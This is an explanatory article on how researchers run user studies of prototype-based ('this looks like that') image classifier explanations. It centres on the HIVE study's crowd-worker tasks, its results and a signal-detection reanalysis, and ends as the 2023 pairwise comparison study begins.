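# User studies of prototype-based explanations: how researchers test whether people understand "this looks like that"

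## What the explanations show and what it means to understand them

A prototype-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's decision by pointing to examples. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. A prototype is a training image, or part of one, that the classifier uses as a reference when it classifies a new image, called the query image. The explanation shows the two side by side. For example, it may pair part of a bird in the query image with a similar-looking part of a bird in a training image, and the resemblance counts as evidence that both birds belong to the same species.

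Models that compare images part by part in this way are called part-prototype networks. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; published in 2019) introduced the first well-known one, ProtoPNet. The paper contrasts it with post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a classifier that has already been trained. A post-hoc explanation may misdescribe what the classifier computed, whereas ProtoPNet's explanation lists the comparisons the network used to calculate its answer.

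An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still confuse people. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the usual reasons for considering ProtoPNet interpretable: its last step is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. A programmer can check the first two in the code, but finding out whether the prototypes mean anything to people requires user studies. Chen and colleagues supported that claim with worked examples and did not test it on people.

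Most of these models learn from CUB-200-2011 (CUB), a set of photographs of 200 bird species. Many of the species differ only in details such as a wing bar or the colour of the throat, which suits a method that compares parts. The dataset also suits experimenters, because few lay people know the species well enough to answer without the explanation.

### From a photograph to a decision

Chen and colleagues use a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow as an example. ProtoPNet passes the photograph through a convolutional neural network, the standard kind of network for images, which turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a vector, a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that encodes one region of the photograph. The photograph is 224 pixels on each side, so each cell corresponds to a square roughly 32 pixels wide, although its vector also draws on pixels outside that square.

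The prototypes are vectors of the same length. ProtoPNet has ten for each species, which makes 2,000 on CUB. For every prototype the network computes d², the squared distance between the prototype and a cell, for all 49 cells, and converts each distance into a similarity score:

score = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is natural, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The network then keeps only the highest of each prototype's 49 scores, so each prototype is matched to its nearest region, wherever that region lies in the photograph.

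Let ε be 0.0001, a value chosen for illustration. A squared distance of 0.1 then gives a score of log(1.1 / 0.1001), or about 2.40. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.69, a squared distance of 10 gives about 0.10, and an exact match gives about 9.21. The score rises steeply near the prototype and changes little further away. For the sparrow photograph, Chen and colleagues report a score of 3.954 for a prototype of a clay-coloured sparrow's head and 1.447 for the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar species. With the same ε, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. A reader who sees "3.954" next to two pictures cannot tell whether that is high, because the scale has no natural unit and its maximum depends on ε.

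To reach a decision, the network multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. Training begins with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. A later stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, so that a species' total comes mostly from its own prototypes. A reduced case with two species, two prototypes each, weights of 1 within a species and 0 across species looks like this:

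| Prototype | d² to its nearest region | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow, head | 0.1 | 2.40 |
| Clay-coloured sparrow, wing bar | 1 | 0.69 |
| Brewer's sparrow, head | 1 | 0.69 |
| Brewer's sparrow, wing bar | 1 | 0.69 |

The clay-coloured sparrow's total is 3.09 and the Brewer's sparrow's is 1.39, so the model classifies the bird as a clay-coloured sparrow. A standard function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities, here about 85% and 15%.

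With ten prototypes per species, the species with the best single match can still have a lower total score than another. Suppose one species has an excellent match at d² = 0.01, which scores 4.61, and nine distant ones at d² = 10. Its total is 5.46. A second species with ten middling matches at d² = 1 totals 6.93 and is chosen instead. Even if the explanation shows every match, someone who looks only for the most convincing pair of pictures would name the wrong species.

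The network compares vectors and does not use the pictures shown to people. Training first moves each prototype close to image regions of its own species and away from those of other species. At this point the prototype is only a point in an abstract space. The next stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest vector from a training image of the same species, which links it to a particular photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the scores of the two leading species are far enough apart. To display the prototype, the software draws the smallest rectangle around the 5% of pixels that respond to it most strongly.

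That rectangle can mislead viewers. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili, 2023) shows a case in which the network responds to scattered patches of background, but the rectangle drawn around them includes part of the subject. Some later methods show each prototype as several pictures, which gives viewers more information.

A complete ProtoPNet explanation contains much more than one pair of pictures. For a single predicted species, it includes ten prototypes with their source images, heatmaps showing where each one matched, the similarity scores and the weights. Kim, Meister and colleagues, who list these parts in *HIVE*, a framework for user studies (2021; in print 2022), count it among the most complex explanations that any model produces.

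Later part-prototype networks are designed to shorten the list of prototypes in an explanation. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) proposes ProtoTree, which arranges the prototypes in a decision tree. At each fork, the model checks whether one prototype is present in the query image and takes the matching branch. The version for CUB has about 200 prototypes and uses eight on average for one image. An explanation can take the form "red chest, black wing, no black stripe near the eye: scarlet tanager".

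*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduces ProtoPool, which keeps ProtoPNet's sum of scores but lets species share prototypes. The 200 species draw on a pool of 202 prototypes, and each uses at most ten, so two kinds of warbler can share a prototype showing a patch of yellow feathers. ProtoPool also lowers a prototype's score when the prototype resembles every part of the image about equally, which discourages matches with the background.

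Readers have to interpret the two designs differently. ProtoTree counts the absence of a feature as evidence, and Rymarczyk and colleagues object that a path made up of absences explains little. A bird without red feathers, a long beak or wide wings may be a sparrow, but many other birds also fit that description. Nauta and colleagues consider the use of absences a strength because people also reason by ruling things out, and because it keeps the number of prototypes down. These arguments don't settle the disagreement, which depends on what readers do with such a path.

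### Four things a person may or may not understand

Davoodi and colleagues split the interpretability of these models into the prototype itself, its similarity to the matched region, and the process that leads from matches to a decision. The HIVE study adds a practical concern, whether people notice when the model is wrong. A person can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others, so each needs its own kind of question.

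**What the prototype depicts.** A rectangle around a sparrow's head might stand for the beak, the stripe above the eye, the buff colour or the blurred grass behind the bird. Davoodi and colleagues give an example of a prototype that points to irrelevant background. They also warn of a failure that is harder to notice, where the presentation leads people to believe they have grasped a concept when the model responds to something else. Recognition questions test for this by asking participants to find the same thing in a new image. In *DisParQ* (2026), for instance, participants see a prototype and choose which of four lettered regions in another picture matches it. A less strict version shows two prototypes and asks which one better captures an identifying part of the bird. This measures whether a prototype looks sensible, but not whether the participant has in mind the part the model responds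 to.

**Why the two regions count as similar.** Researchers usually ask participants to rate how alike the prototype and the matched region look. Kim and colleagues collect such ratings for ProtoPNet's matches, and *ProDG* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for a related kind of prototype. The ratings often differ from the model's similarity scores. Even when they agree, the reasons may differ. A participant may think two heads look alike because both are brown, while the network's vectors are close because both have a pale stripe. ProtoPNet gives a similarity score without explaining it. To address this, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each prototype after training.

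The direct way to test whether people understand how the matches lead to the model's decision is to have them use the explanation to predict that decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, a widely used guide to evaluating explanations, call this forward simulation and stress that the right answer is the model's output, whether or not that output is true. They also describe a harder version, counterfactual simulation, in which people must say what would have to change in the input for the model to decide otherwise. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which takes the method beyond bird photographs, two groups of 25 users tried to predict the decisions of a program that drives a car in a racing game.

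A good prediction task for part-prototype networks has to show people the information the model uses. Someone who sees the pictures but neither the scores nor the weights can't do the addition from the table above, and can only guess from the overall impression. Davoodi and colleagues criticize HIVE on these grounds, because it hides the scores and groups the prototypes by class. The argument for hiding the scores is that participants in pilot studies had trouble with the full display. Both points are fair, since a faithful display may overwhelm people, but simplifying it means testing a simpler explanation than the model produces.

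**When the decision is wrong.** The single ProtoPNet models that Chen and colleagues trained on cropped CUB photographs classified between 76.1% and 80.2% of the test images correctly. About one in four or five explanations supports the wrong species, and these have the same ten prototypes and heatmaps as the rest. Kim and colleagues devised two tasks for this situation. In the agreement task, participants see one prediction with its explanation and say whether they believe the prediction is correct. In the distinction task, they see explanations for four candidate species side by side and pick the correct species.

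People shown one answer and ten pieces of evidence for it tend to look for reasons why it could be true, which psychologists call confirmation bias, and so they agree too easily. The distinction task counters this by having participants compare four competing explanations. The same screen can also serve as a prediction task if the experimenter asks which species the model chose instead of which one is correct. The two questions have different answers whenever the model errs. In those cases, a participant who follows the model's reasoning perfectly will be wrong about the correct species unless something in the explanation reveals the error.

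### Ratings, choices and the chance level

Participants in these tasks either give a rating on a scale, for example from 1 ("not similar") to 5 ("very similar"), or make a forced choice, in which they must pick one of the given options.

Ratings are easy to collect and suit almost any question, but they have no right answer, and people may use the same scale differently. Davoodi and colleagues reject fine-grained ratings because people differ widely when they rate a vague concept on a scale whose numbers have no agreed meaning. Kim and colleagues caution against self-reported judgements and use the distinction task, which has a right answer, as their main measure.

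A forced choice avoids the problem of the scale, but participants have to pick one prototype even when both are bad. A method can therefore come first in a series of comparisons without having any good prototypes. With ratings, a participant can give both prototypes low scores.

When a question has a right answer, researchers compare the share of correct answers with the chance level, which is the share that random guessing would give. This is 50% with two options and 25% with four, so 40% correct is below chance with two options but clearly above it with four. If participants are only asked which of two prototypes they prefer, a 50% split means that the group shows no preference.

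In the agreement task, if eight of the ten predictions shown are correct, a participant who believes all of them scores 80% without looking at a single prototype. If only five are correct, the same participant scores 50%, with 100% on the correct predictions and 0% on the incorrect ones. An overall percentage doesn't show this split, so researchers have to report scores for correct and incorrect predictions separately.

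Researchers used both ways of asking before part-prototype networks existed, to test explanations in case-based reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence that solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one. The earliest human test of past cases as explanations that Gates and Leake know of in their survey, *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, is *An Evaluation of the Usefulness of Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham, Doyle and Loughrey, 2003). In that study, 37 people judged how convincing a system's predictions of blood alcohol levels were when it showed a similar earlier case, a rule or no explanation. They rated the predictions significantly more convincing with cases than with rules.

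Convincing people is a questionable goal, though, when the prediction may be wrong. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson returned to the same subject and asked participants to rate on a five-point scale whether an explanation was convincing, informative and a reason to trust the system in future. They chose 12 cases so that the system would get about half wrong, and did not tell participants which. A high rating for an explanation of a wrong prediction counts against that explanation.

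*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015; first presented in 2014) reports an early test whose questions had right answers. The model sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by one real member, its prototype. Twenty-four participants each saw the ingredients of 16 unnamed recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half of the questions, they saw the ingredients of each cluster's prototype, a typical recipe. For the other half, they saw an equally long list of each cluster's most characteristic ingredients, produced by latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard statistical method.

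Participants sorted 85.9% of the recipes correctly with prototypes and 71.3% with the lists, where guessing would have given between 17% and 25%. They took about the same time with each. They reported no significant preference for either form of explanation, so they apparently did not notice that they did better with prototypes. A study that relied on ratings alone would have found no significant difference between the two. The sample was small and recipes are easier to read than image patches, so we can't infer much about ProtoPNet from the size of the gain.

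### Lay people and real users

Who the participants are also matters. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish application-grounded evaluation, in which real users carry out real tasks, from human-grounded evaluation, in which lay people carry out simplified ones. In an application-grounded study, doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model, and researchers would judge success by the quality of the diagnoses. Asking crowd workers to compare image patches of sparrows is human-grounded evaluation. Doshi-Velez and Kim also accept computed measures without participants, preferably for types of model that human tests have already shown to be interpretable.

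Simplified tasks let researchers use lay participants, who are easier to find and cost less than specialists, so samples can be larger. They also let the experimenter control what people see. Lack of expertise is useful when the task involves bird photographs. Kim and colleagues want answers that depend on the explanation, and someone who can't tell one sparrow from another has little else to rely on. They also leave out the species names. Davoodi and colleagues ask only that participants know what a bird is.

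The same precautions also remove the prior knowledge that people use in practice. A radiologist reading a scan can use her training to reject a match on medical grounds, or she can accept a bad match because the diagnosis seemed right anyway. A crowd worker comparing four unnamed sparrows has no such knowledge to draw on. Success in the simplified task therefore shows that the pictures carry usable information, but not how an expert would weigh that information against her own knowledge. For real applications, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by people help others with the same task. They consider it an open problem which features a simplified task must keep for its results to carry over to the real one.

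## The HIVE study of 2022: telling correct predictions from incorrect ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues say that HIVE was the first study to test the part-prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree on people. In this human-grounded study, crowd workers looked at bird photographs and judged a model's answers. The main question was whether people notice when the model is wrong. The final version, published in 2022, has more studies than the 2021 preprint and some quite different results.

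### Nineteen studies with fifty people each

The final version reports 19 studies, each testing one explanation method on one task with 50 people. The 950 participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. They lived in the United States, had completed more than 1,000 jobs on the site with an approval rate of at least 98%, and were paid $12 an hour. Most had heard of machine learning or knew the basics, and few knew more. Each study used ten sets of images, with five people per set, so that the averages didn't depend on a single selection of images.

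Kim and colleagues compared two prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two methods that explain predictions using heatmaps. GradCAM works post hoc, highlighting the image regions that counted towards a given class in an ordinary neural network. BagNet is a network designed to be interpretable. It collects evidence for each class from small patches of the image, displays that evidence as a heatmap, and chooses the class whose heatmap has the highest sum. On CUB, the four models had roughly similar accuracy: 81.0% for the network behind GradCAM, 74.2% for BagNet, 79.9% for ProtoPNet and 81.7% for ProtoTree.

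Only five of the 19 studies cover prototype methods, two of them ProtoPNet and three ProtoTree. The other 14 cover heatmap methods, which Kim and colleagues tested on both CUB and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

For the bird photographs, participants saw labels such as "Species 45" instead of species names. Before starting, they read a plain-language description of the method and saw its explanation for one correct and one incorrect prediction. They could reopen the description at any time.

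### What was left of the ProtoPNet explanation

Kim and colleagues simplified the ProtoPNet explanation because of trouble in the pilot studies. The supplementary material for "HIVE" lists the changes. The researchers removed the heatmaps, the similarity scores, the weights and the total evidence for each species, and kept the pairs of pictures showing a prototype and the region that matched it. They also pruned 331 of the 2,000 prototypes, which left about eight per species. Participants saw the pairs for one species in the agreement task and for four in the distinction task, because nobody could review all 200 species.

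Difficulty was one reason Kim and colleagues hid the scores. They also wanted to know which pairs people found similar, and a number next to each pair would have influenced the answers. For the same reason, they shuffled the pairs, which ProtoPNet normally lists from highest score to lowest.

It is unclear whether Kim and colleagues shuffled the pairs in both tasks. The supplement describes the shuffling as applying generally. But according to the on-screen instructions for the agreement task, reproduced in the preprint, the pairs ran from high to low similarity and the model gave more importance to those with higher similarity. According to the instructions for the distinction task, the order was random. If the agreement study used the screen shown in the preprint, its participants had a strong hint about the model's ranking that participants in the distinction study did not have.

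Even in the shortened version, the distinction task required roughly 130 ratings per participant. Participants rated the similarity of every pair for four species in each of four photographs, with about eight prototypes per species. The average session lasted 10.9 minutes, including the introduction, which leaves about five seconds per pair. Some of the errors below may therefore come from haste.

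HIVE shortened ProtoTree's explanations differently because the tree has 511 nodes and a path through it can take up to ten decisions. In the distinction task, participants saw all but the last two of the model's decisions, then made those two themselves by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. Two yes-or-no decisions lead to four possible species, the same number as in the other distinction tasks.

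### One prediction at a time

In the agreement task, each participant saw five correct and five incorrect predictions in random order, each with its explanation. Participants rated each prediction on a four-point scale from "confident prediction is incorrect" to "confident prediction is correct". Kim and colleagues counted the top two ratings as believing the prediction.

With ProtoPNet, participants believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. With GradCAM, they believed 72.4% and 67.2%. The two methods were nearly equal on correct predictions, but participants rejected far more of the incorrect ones with ProtoPNet, a difference that would not show up in results for correct predictions alone.

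Two separate things determine such a pair of percentages: how well people can tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and how readily they believe any prediction at all. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates them. It assumes that each explanation leaves the participant with some impression of how convincing it is, that correct predictions are more convincing on average, and that the participant believes every prediction above a personal threshold. If the impressions follow a bell curve in both groups, the distance between the two averages is

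d′ = z(share of correct predictions believed) − z(share of incorrect predictions believed)

Here z converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of 0 means people cannot tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Someone who judges 75% of each kind correctly has a d′ of 1.35.

For ProtoPNet, z(0.732) is 0.62 and z(0.536) is 0.09, so d′ is 0.53. For GradCAM, z(0.724) is 0.59 and z(0.672) is 0.45, so d′ is 0.15. The threshold, c, is the negative of the average of the two z values. It is zero for someone with no leaning and negative for someone who tends to believe the predictions.

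| Method (CUB) | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | −0.35 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | −0.44 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | −0.52 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | −0.37 |

The percentages come from Kim and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from their group averages. ProtoPNet and BagNet gave people some ability to spot errors, while GradCAM and ProtoTree gave them almost none. With every method, people tended to believe the model's predictions.

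The values of d′ are only approximate, because they treat 50 people as one, and participants' thresholds may have differed considerably. With ProtoPNet, the share of incorrect predictions they caught had a standard deviation of 35.9 points between participants. If everyone had been equally likely to catch each error, chance over five predictions would have produced a standard deviation of about 22 points. So some participants must have been much more inclined to trust the model than others, or some sets of images contained much more convincing errors. Averaging over people with different thresholds usually makes d′ too low.

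A d′ of 0.53 is too low to be useful in practice. The experiment used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, but this ProtoPNet is right about 80% of the time. If people believed the same shares of correct and incorrect predictions in that natural mix, they would judge about 68% of the predictions correctly, whereas someone who believed every prediction would be right about 80% of the time. About 70% of the predictions they rejected would be correct. The explanations would help a little with the predictions they believed, about 84% of which would be correct, compared with 80% overall.

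#### Is this confirmation bias?

Kim and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias. Their data clearly show that participants tended to believe the model's predictions, but not that the explanations caused this.

To show that, the study would have needed a group that saw the same predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left this group out because a photograph labelled "Species 90" contains no information about whether the label is right, so participants could only have guessed. That is a good argument for accuracy, which we know in advance would be 50%, but we don't know how many predictions such a group would have believed. Participants believed 63% of ProtoPNet's predictions overall. If people believe 63% of a computer's answers by default, the explanations added nothing to their trust.

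It may also be reasonable for participants to lean towards believing the classifier. Most people expect a published classifier to be right more often than not, and this one is. In a set where half of the answers are wrong, a participant with that expectation will believe too many of them, even if their reasoning is sound.

The evidence for the bias is weaker for ProtoPNet than for GradCAM. With 50 participants and the spread given above, ProtoPNet's 53.6% has a standard error of about five points, so it is compatible with 50%. GradCAM's 67.2% is about five standard errors above 50%. The average confidence in ProtoPNet's incorrect predictions was 2.4, just below the midpoint of 2.5.

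#### The part played by example images

Unlike a heatmap, ProtoPNet's explanation includes photographs of other birds of the predicted species, because every prototype comes with its source image. A participant can therefore ignore the matched parts and compare the birds.

Kim and colleagues noticed this and retested GradCAM and BagNet with three example images of the predicted class beside each heatmap. On CUB, participants then believed 83.2% of GradCAM's correct predictions and 63.2% of its incorrect ones, compared with 83.6% and 55.6% for BagNet. GradCAM's d′ rose from 0.15 to 0.62 and BagNet's from 0.50 to 0.84, so both ended up above ProtoPNet's 0.53.

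The difference between 0.53 and 0.62 is too small to rank the methods. But ProtoPNet's clear lead over GradCAM disappears once both groups can see what the predicted species looks like. ProtoPNet's explanations may have helped participants more through the photographs of birds than through the part-to-part matching. A condition with the examples alone would have settled the question, but the study did not include one.

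#### Where people lose the thread with ProtoTree

Kim and colleagues tested whether crowd workers can read a decision tree, because not knowing how could have explained ProtoTree's result. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a small tree that classifies fruit, so they could follow its branches.

The researchers also ran a version of the agreement task better suited to a tree. Participants marked the first step in the model's path that they disagreed with, instead of rating the similarity at each node. They scored 52.8%, against 53.6% in the original version, and neither figure differs significantly from 50%. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in the individual steps. It is easy to tell whether a feature is there in the fruit example, but in the bird tree participants have to decide whether a small patch from one photograph is "present" in another without knowing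 which aspect of the patch counts.

### Four explanations side by side

In the distinction task for GradCAM and BagNet, each participant judged ten photographs, five of which the model had classified correctly. The four candidate classes were the model's top four, or its top three plus the true class if it had misclassified the photograph. For these two methods, the same screen also served as a prediction task.

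| Method (CUB) | Picked the correct species, model right | Picked the correct species, model wrong | Picked the model's choice, model right | Picked the model's choice, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

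When the model was right, participants scored above the chance level of 25% with all four methods, though only narrowly with ProtoTree, at 33.8%. ProtoTree participants had to get two yes-or-no decisions right. If they were equally good at both, 33.8% corresponds to about 58% correct on each, compared with 50% for guessing.

GradCAM's row shows that the heatmaps helped people see what the network had decided but didn't help them correct it. When the network was wrong, 53.6% of the answers named the class it had chosen, about twice the chance level, but only 26.4% named the true species, which is close to chance.

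We can't make the same comparison for prototypes. ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to work through that Kim and colleagues reduced the task to four photographs and used only ones the model had classified correctly. ProtoTree's participants saw ten, also all correctly classified. When the model is right, its choice is the correct species, so the 54.5% could mean that people recognised the bird or that they worked out the model's choice. It doesn't show how people would do when ProtoPNet makes a mistake, which is the case the study set out to examine. The only evidence on mistakes comes from the agreement task.

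#### Why GradCAM comes first here and third there

ProtoPNet was much better than GradCAM at helping people separate correct from incorrect predictions in the agreement task, but GradCAM led by 71.2% to 54.5% in the distinction task. This may be partly because the tasks measure different abilities, but the display is a more specific explanation.

For the distinction task, Kim and colleagues put GradCAM's four heatmaps on a common colour scale to preserve the differences in intensity between classes. A participant who picked the reddest heatmap would often have picked the class the network predicted. In the agreement task, the single heatmap was stretched to fill the whole scale, so its overall intensity gave no information. GradCAM did well in the distinction task, where participants had this cue, and badly in the agreement task.

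Participants never saw ProtoPNet's similarity scores, its equivalent of that colour scale, so they had to estimate the strength of the evidence by eye from about 33 pairs of pictures. The comparison between 71.2% and 54.5% is therefore between a method that showed participants how strong its evidence was and one that did not. This is an inference from the study's design, and it could be tested directly by showing ProtoPNet's scores to half of the participants.

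A common scale helps only if people can see the differences between heatmaps, and with BagNet they may not have been able to. BagNet's heatmaps also had such a scale, and by design the model predicts the class with the most strongly coloured heatmap, so picking the reddest one should have worked even better. Yet participants found the predicted class in only 50.4% of the cases where BagNet was right and 30.0% of those where it was wrong. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar.

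The ranking of the methods also changed between the preprint and the final paper. The preprint tested the heatmap methods only on ImageNet photographs and without the agreement task. In the distinction task, GradCAM scored 27.8%, no better than chance, while ProtoPNet scored 54.5%, the same as in the final paper. These scores weren't directly comparable, because GradCAM was tested on everyday objects, half of them misclassified, and ProtoPNet on correctly classified birds. Readers of the preprint could therefore wrongly conclude that prototypes were about twice as good as GradCAM. Once Kim and colleagues tested GradCAM on birds and reported correct predictions separately, it scored higher than ProtoPNet.

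GradCAM also improved on ImageNet, to 51.2% on correct predictions and 30.0% on incorrect ones, an average of about 41%. The researchers had changed the heatmaps' colour scale between versions. In the preprint, they set it by the highest and lowest values across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, whereas in the final version they used only the four heatmaps on the screen. This easily overlooked change probably raised the result by at least several points, though it may not account for the whole improvement, because the participants were also different people.

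Showing participants the true class name did not help either. Kim and colleagues repeated the task with the name shown because ImageNet photographs often contain several objects. On correct predictions, participants' accuracy fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with GradCAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The researchers suggest that people who know the name look for the heatmap that best covers the object, which is a poor guide to the right answer.

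A check on computed measures supports that suggestion. In the pointing game, a common measure, a heatmap passes if its most intense point falls on the object. On CUB, 92% of GradCAM's heatmaps passed when the network was right. When it was wrong, 83% of the heatmaps for the wrongly predicted species also passed, so the network usually based its prediction on the bird even when it got the species wrong. In line with this, Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between this kind of measure and participants' confidence in a prediction.

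### Do people and models agree on what looks similar?

As they worked through the prototypes, participants rated each pair on a scale from 1 ("not similar") to 4 ("similar"). These ratings can be compared with the participants' own decisions and with the model's similarity scores.

Participants gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of species they judged correct. In both ProtoPNet tasks, these prototypes averaged 2.9, while those of species judged incorrect averaged 2.0 in the agreement task and 2.1 in the distinction task. In the ProtoTree agreement task, the averages were 2.4 and 2.0. Kim and colleagues conclude that participants understood how the model reasons, since they chose the species whose prototypes looked most like the photograph. That is plausible, though people who had already decided on a species might also have rated its prototypes more generously.

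The comparison with the model is harder to interpret. Earlier papers had noted single cases in which a network's similarity scores looked strange to people, and Kim and colleagues wanted to measure how common this was. For ProtoTree, the correlation between participants' ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship.

This is fairly good evidence of a gap. Individual ratings on a four-point scale are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. But even if only a quarter of the variation in the ratings reflected people's settled judgement and the rest was noise, correcting for that would only double the coefficient, to 0.12.

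For ProtoPNet, the researchers compared rankings because the model's scores have no common scale across images. They ranked the prototypes by participants' average ratings and by the model's scores, then calculated Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) between the two rankings. It was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12). Kim and colleagues also take this as a sign of a gap between people and the model.

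The p-values are consistent with correlations calculated from only ten data points, since a ρ of −0.25 then gives p = 0.49 and a ρ of −0.52 gives p = 0.12. The ten points are probably the ranks from first to tenth, because ProtoPNet starts with ten prototypes per species. If so, thousands of ratings were reduced to ten averages. With so few points, only a correlation beyond about 0.63 in either direction is significant, so a fairly strong relationship could easily go undetected. For the agreement task, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.87 to 0.16.

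The minus sign is another problem. It would normally mean that people tended to find the model's best matches the least similar. But Kim and colleagues report "no significant negative correlation" and treat this as evidence of a gap, which only makes sense if a negative correlation would have meant agreement. It would if they correlated the ratings with rank numbers, with rank 1 for the model's best match, because high ratings would then go with low numbers. On that reading, −0.52 suggests agreement between people and ProtoPNet, but the study had too few data points to establish it.

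The on-screen instructions fit this reading. The correlation is about twice as strong in the agreement task, where participants apparently knew that the best matches came first, as in the distinction task, where the order was random. People may have rated the top pairs higher because they knew the model scored them higher. In either case, the ProtoPNet figures are weak evidence that people and the model disagree. A correlation computed over individual pairs, as for ProtoTree, would have been more informative.

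### How well people thought they understood

Participants also rated their own understanding of the method, from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("very good"), after reading the description, after finishing the task, and after learning their score. Across all studies, the average rose from 3.7 to 3.8 and then fell to 3.5. For ProtoPNet's distinction task, it fell at each step, from 4.1 to 3.9 to 3.7.

The drop is small but statistically significant, and the participants' comments explain it. Several people wrote that they had expected to do better, and nobody wrote the opposite. One participant had thought "I had a good idea of the model" and was surprised to have scored little better than guessing. People lowered their rating only after learning how they had done, not after doing the task itself, so a study that stopped after the second question would have recorded "good" understanding alongside scores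 not far above chance.

The ratings also do not reflect how well participants did with each method. Participants rated their understanding at 3.7 after the ProtoTree agreement task, where they did no better than guessing, and at 3.5 after the GradCAM distinction task on CUB, which produced the study's best scores on correct predictions.

By the end of each study, participants had seen a model with explanations and knew its accuracy. They then said how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to use it instead. On average, they required it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds for educational purposes, 8.2 points for a medium-risk use such as recognising groceries at a checkout, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving a car.

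| Study (CUB) | Accuracy of the model with explanations | Extra points, low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, agreement | 79.9% | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| ProtoPNet, distinction | 79.9% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.7 |
| ProtoTree, agreement | 81.7% | 3.8 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| ProtoTree, distinction | 81.7% | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.2 |

These figures show that most participants would give up some accuracy to keep an explanation, but opinions varied widely. Some participants wrote that without an explanation they would have no way to question the model when it was wrong, and others would have switched to a model without explanations for one extra point of accuracy.

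The increase with risk is harder to attribute to explanations. Many participants wrote that riskier uses call for more accurate models. Someone who wants at least 90% accuracy from a self-driving car will enter 90 regardless of the alternative, and the difference from 79.9% can then look like the value they place on explanations. Consistent with this, the largest differences came from the ImageNet studies of BagNet, the least accurate model at 66.7%, where participants asked for up to 17.6 extra points in the high-risk case. The question was also hypothetical, and participants said they would give up accuracy for explanations that had done little, in most of these studies, to help them catch errors.

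Kim and colleagues acknowledged two limits. Each study had only 50 participants, a small sample they accepted so that they could cover four methods under several conditions. The setting was also far from real use, and they would have preferred to see how bird experts choose between methods for a model that identifies birds. In the preprint, they also warned that later researchers could use the framework, even unintentionally, to design experiments that favour methods of their own.

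Other researchers have since used parts of the design. Davoodi and colleagues based their 2023 study partly on objections to it, and later teams reduced the four choices to two. Kim and colleagues published the code for their screens and tasks so that others could reuse them. Running a study is also cheap. The GradCAM distinction task cost $70 for 50 participants.

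## The pairwise study of 2023: seven methods compared by crowd workers

The HIVE study tested two part-prototype networks, using only bird photographs. In an article published in December 2023, Davoodi and colleagues compared six such networks and one method of a different kind on three sets of images. Their participants also came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In three separate experiments, these workers judged whether prototypes made sense, whether the prototypes resembled the regions they had matched, and what the model had decided. In the first two experiments, they saw pictures from two methods side by side and chose between them instead of rating them on a scale.

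### The methods and the images

Three of the six networks were ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool. The other three are later modifications of ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype move relative to one another, so the prototype can still match when the same features appear in different positions. SPARROW adds two training terms that should make prototypes distinct from one another and narrow in what they depict. TesNet trains the prototypes of each class to be orthogonal, so they point in unrelated directions in the network's abstract space and should not duplicate each other.

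The seventh method, ACE, cuts photographs into segments, runs each segment through an existing classifier, and groups the segments that the classifier represents similarly. It does not classify images itself. Each group counts as a concept, and a segment from it can take the place of a prototype. Davoodi and colleagues used ACE as a baseline.

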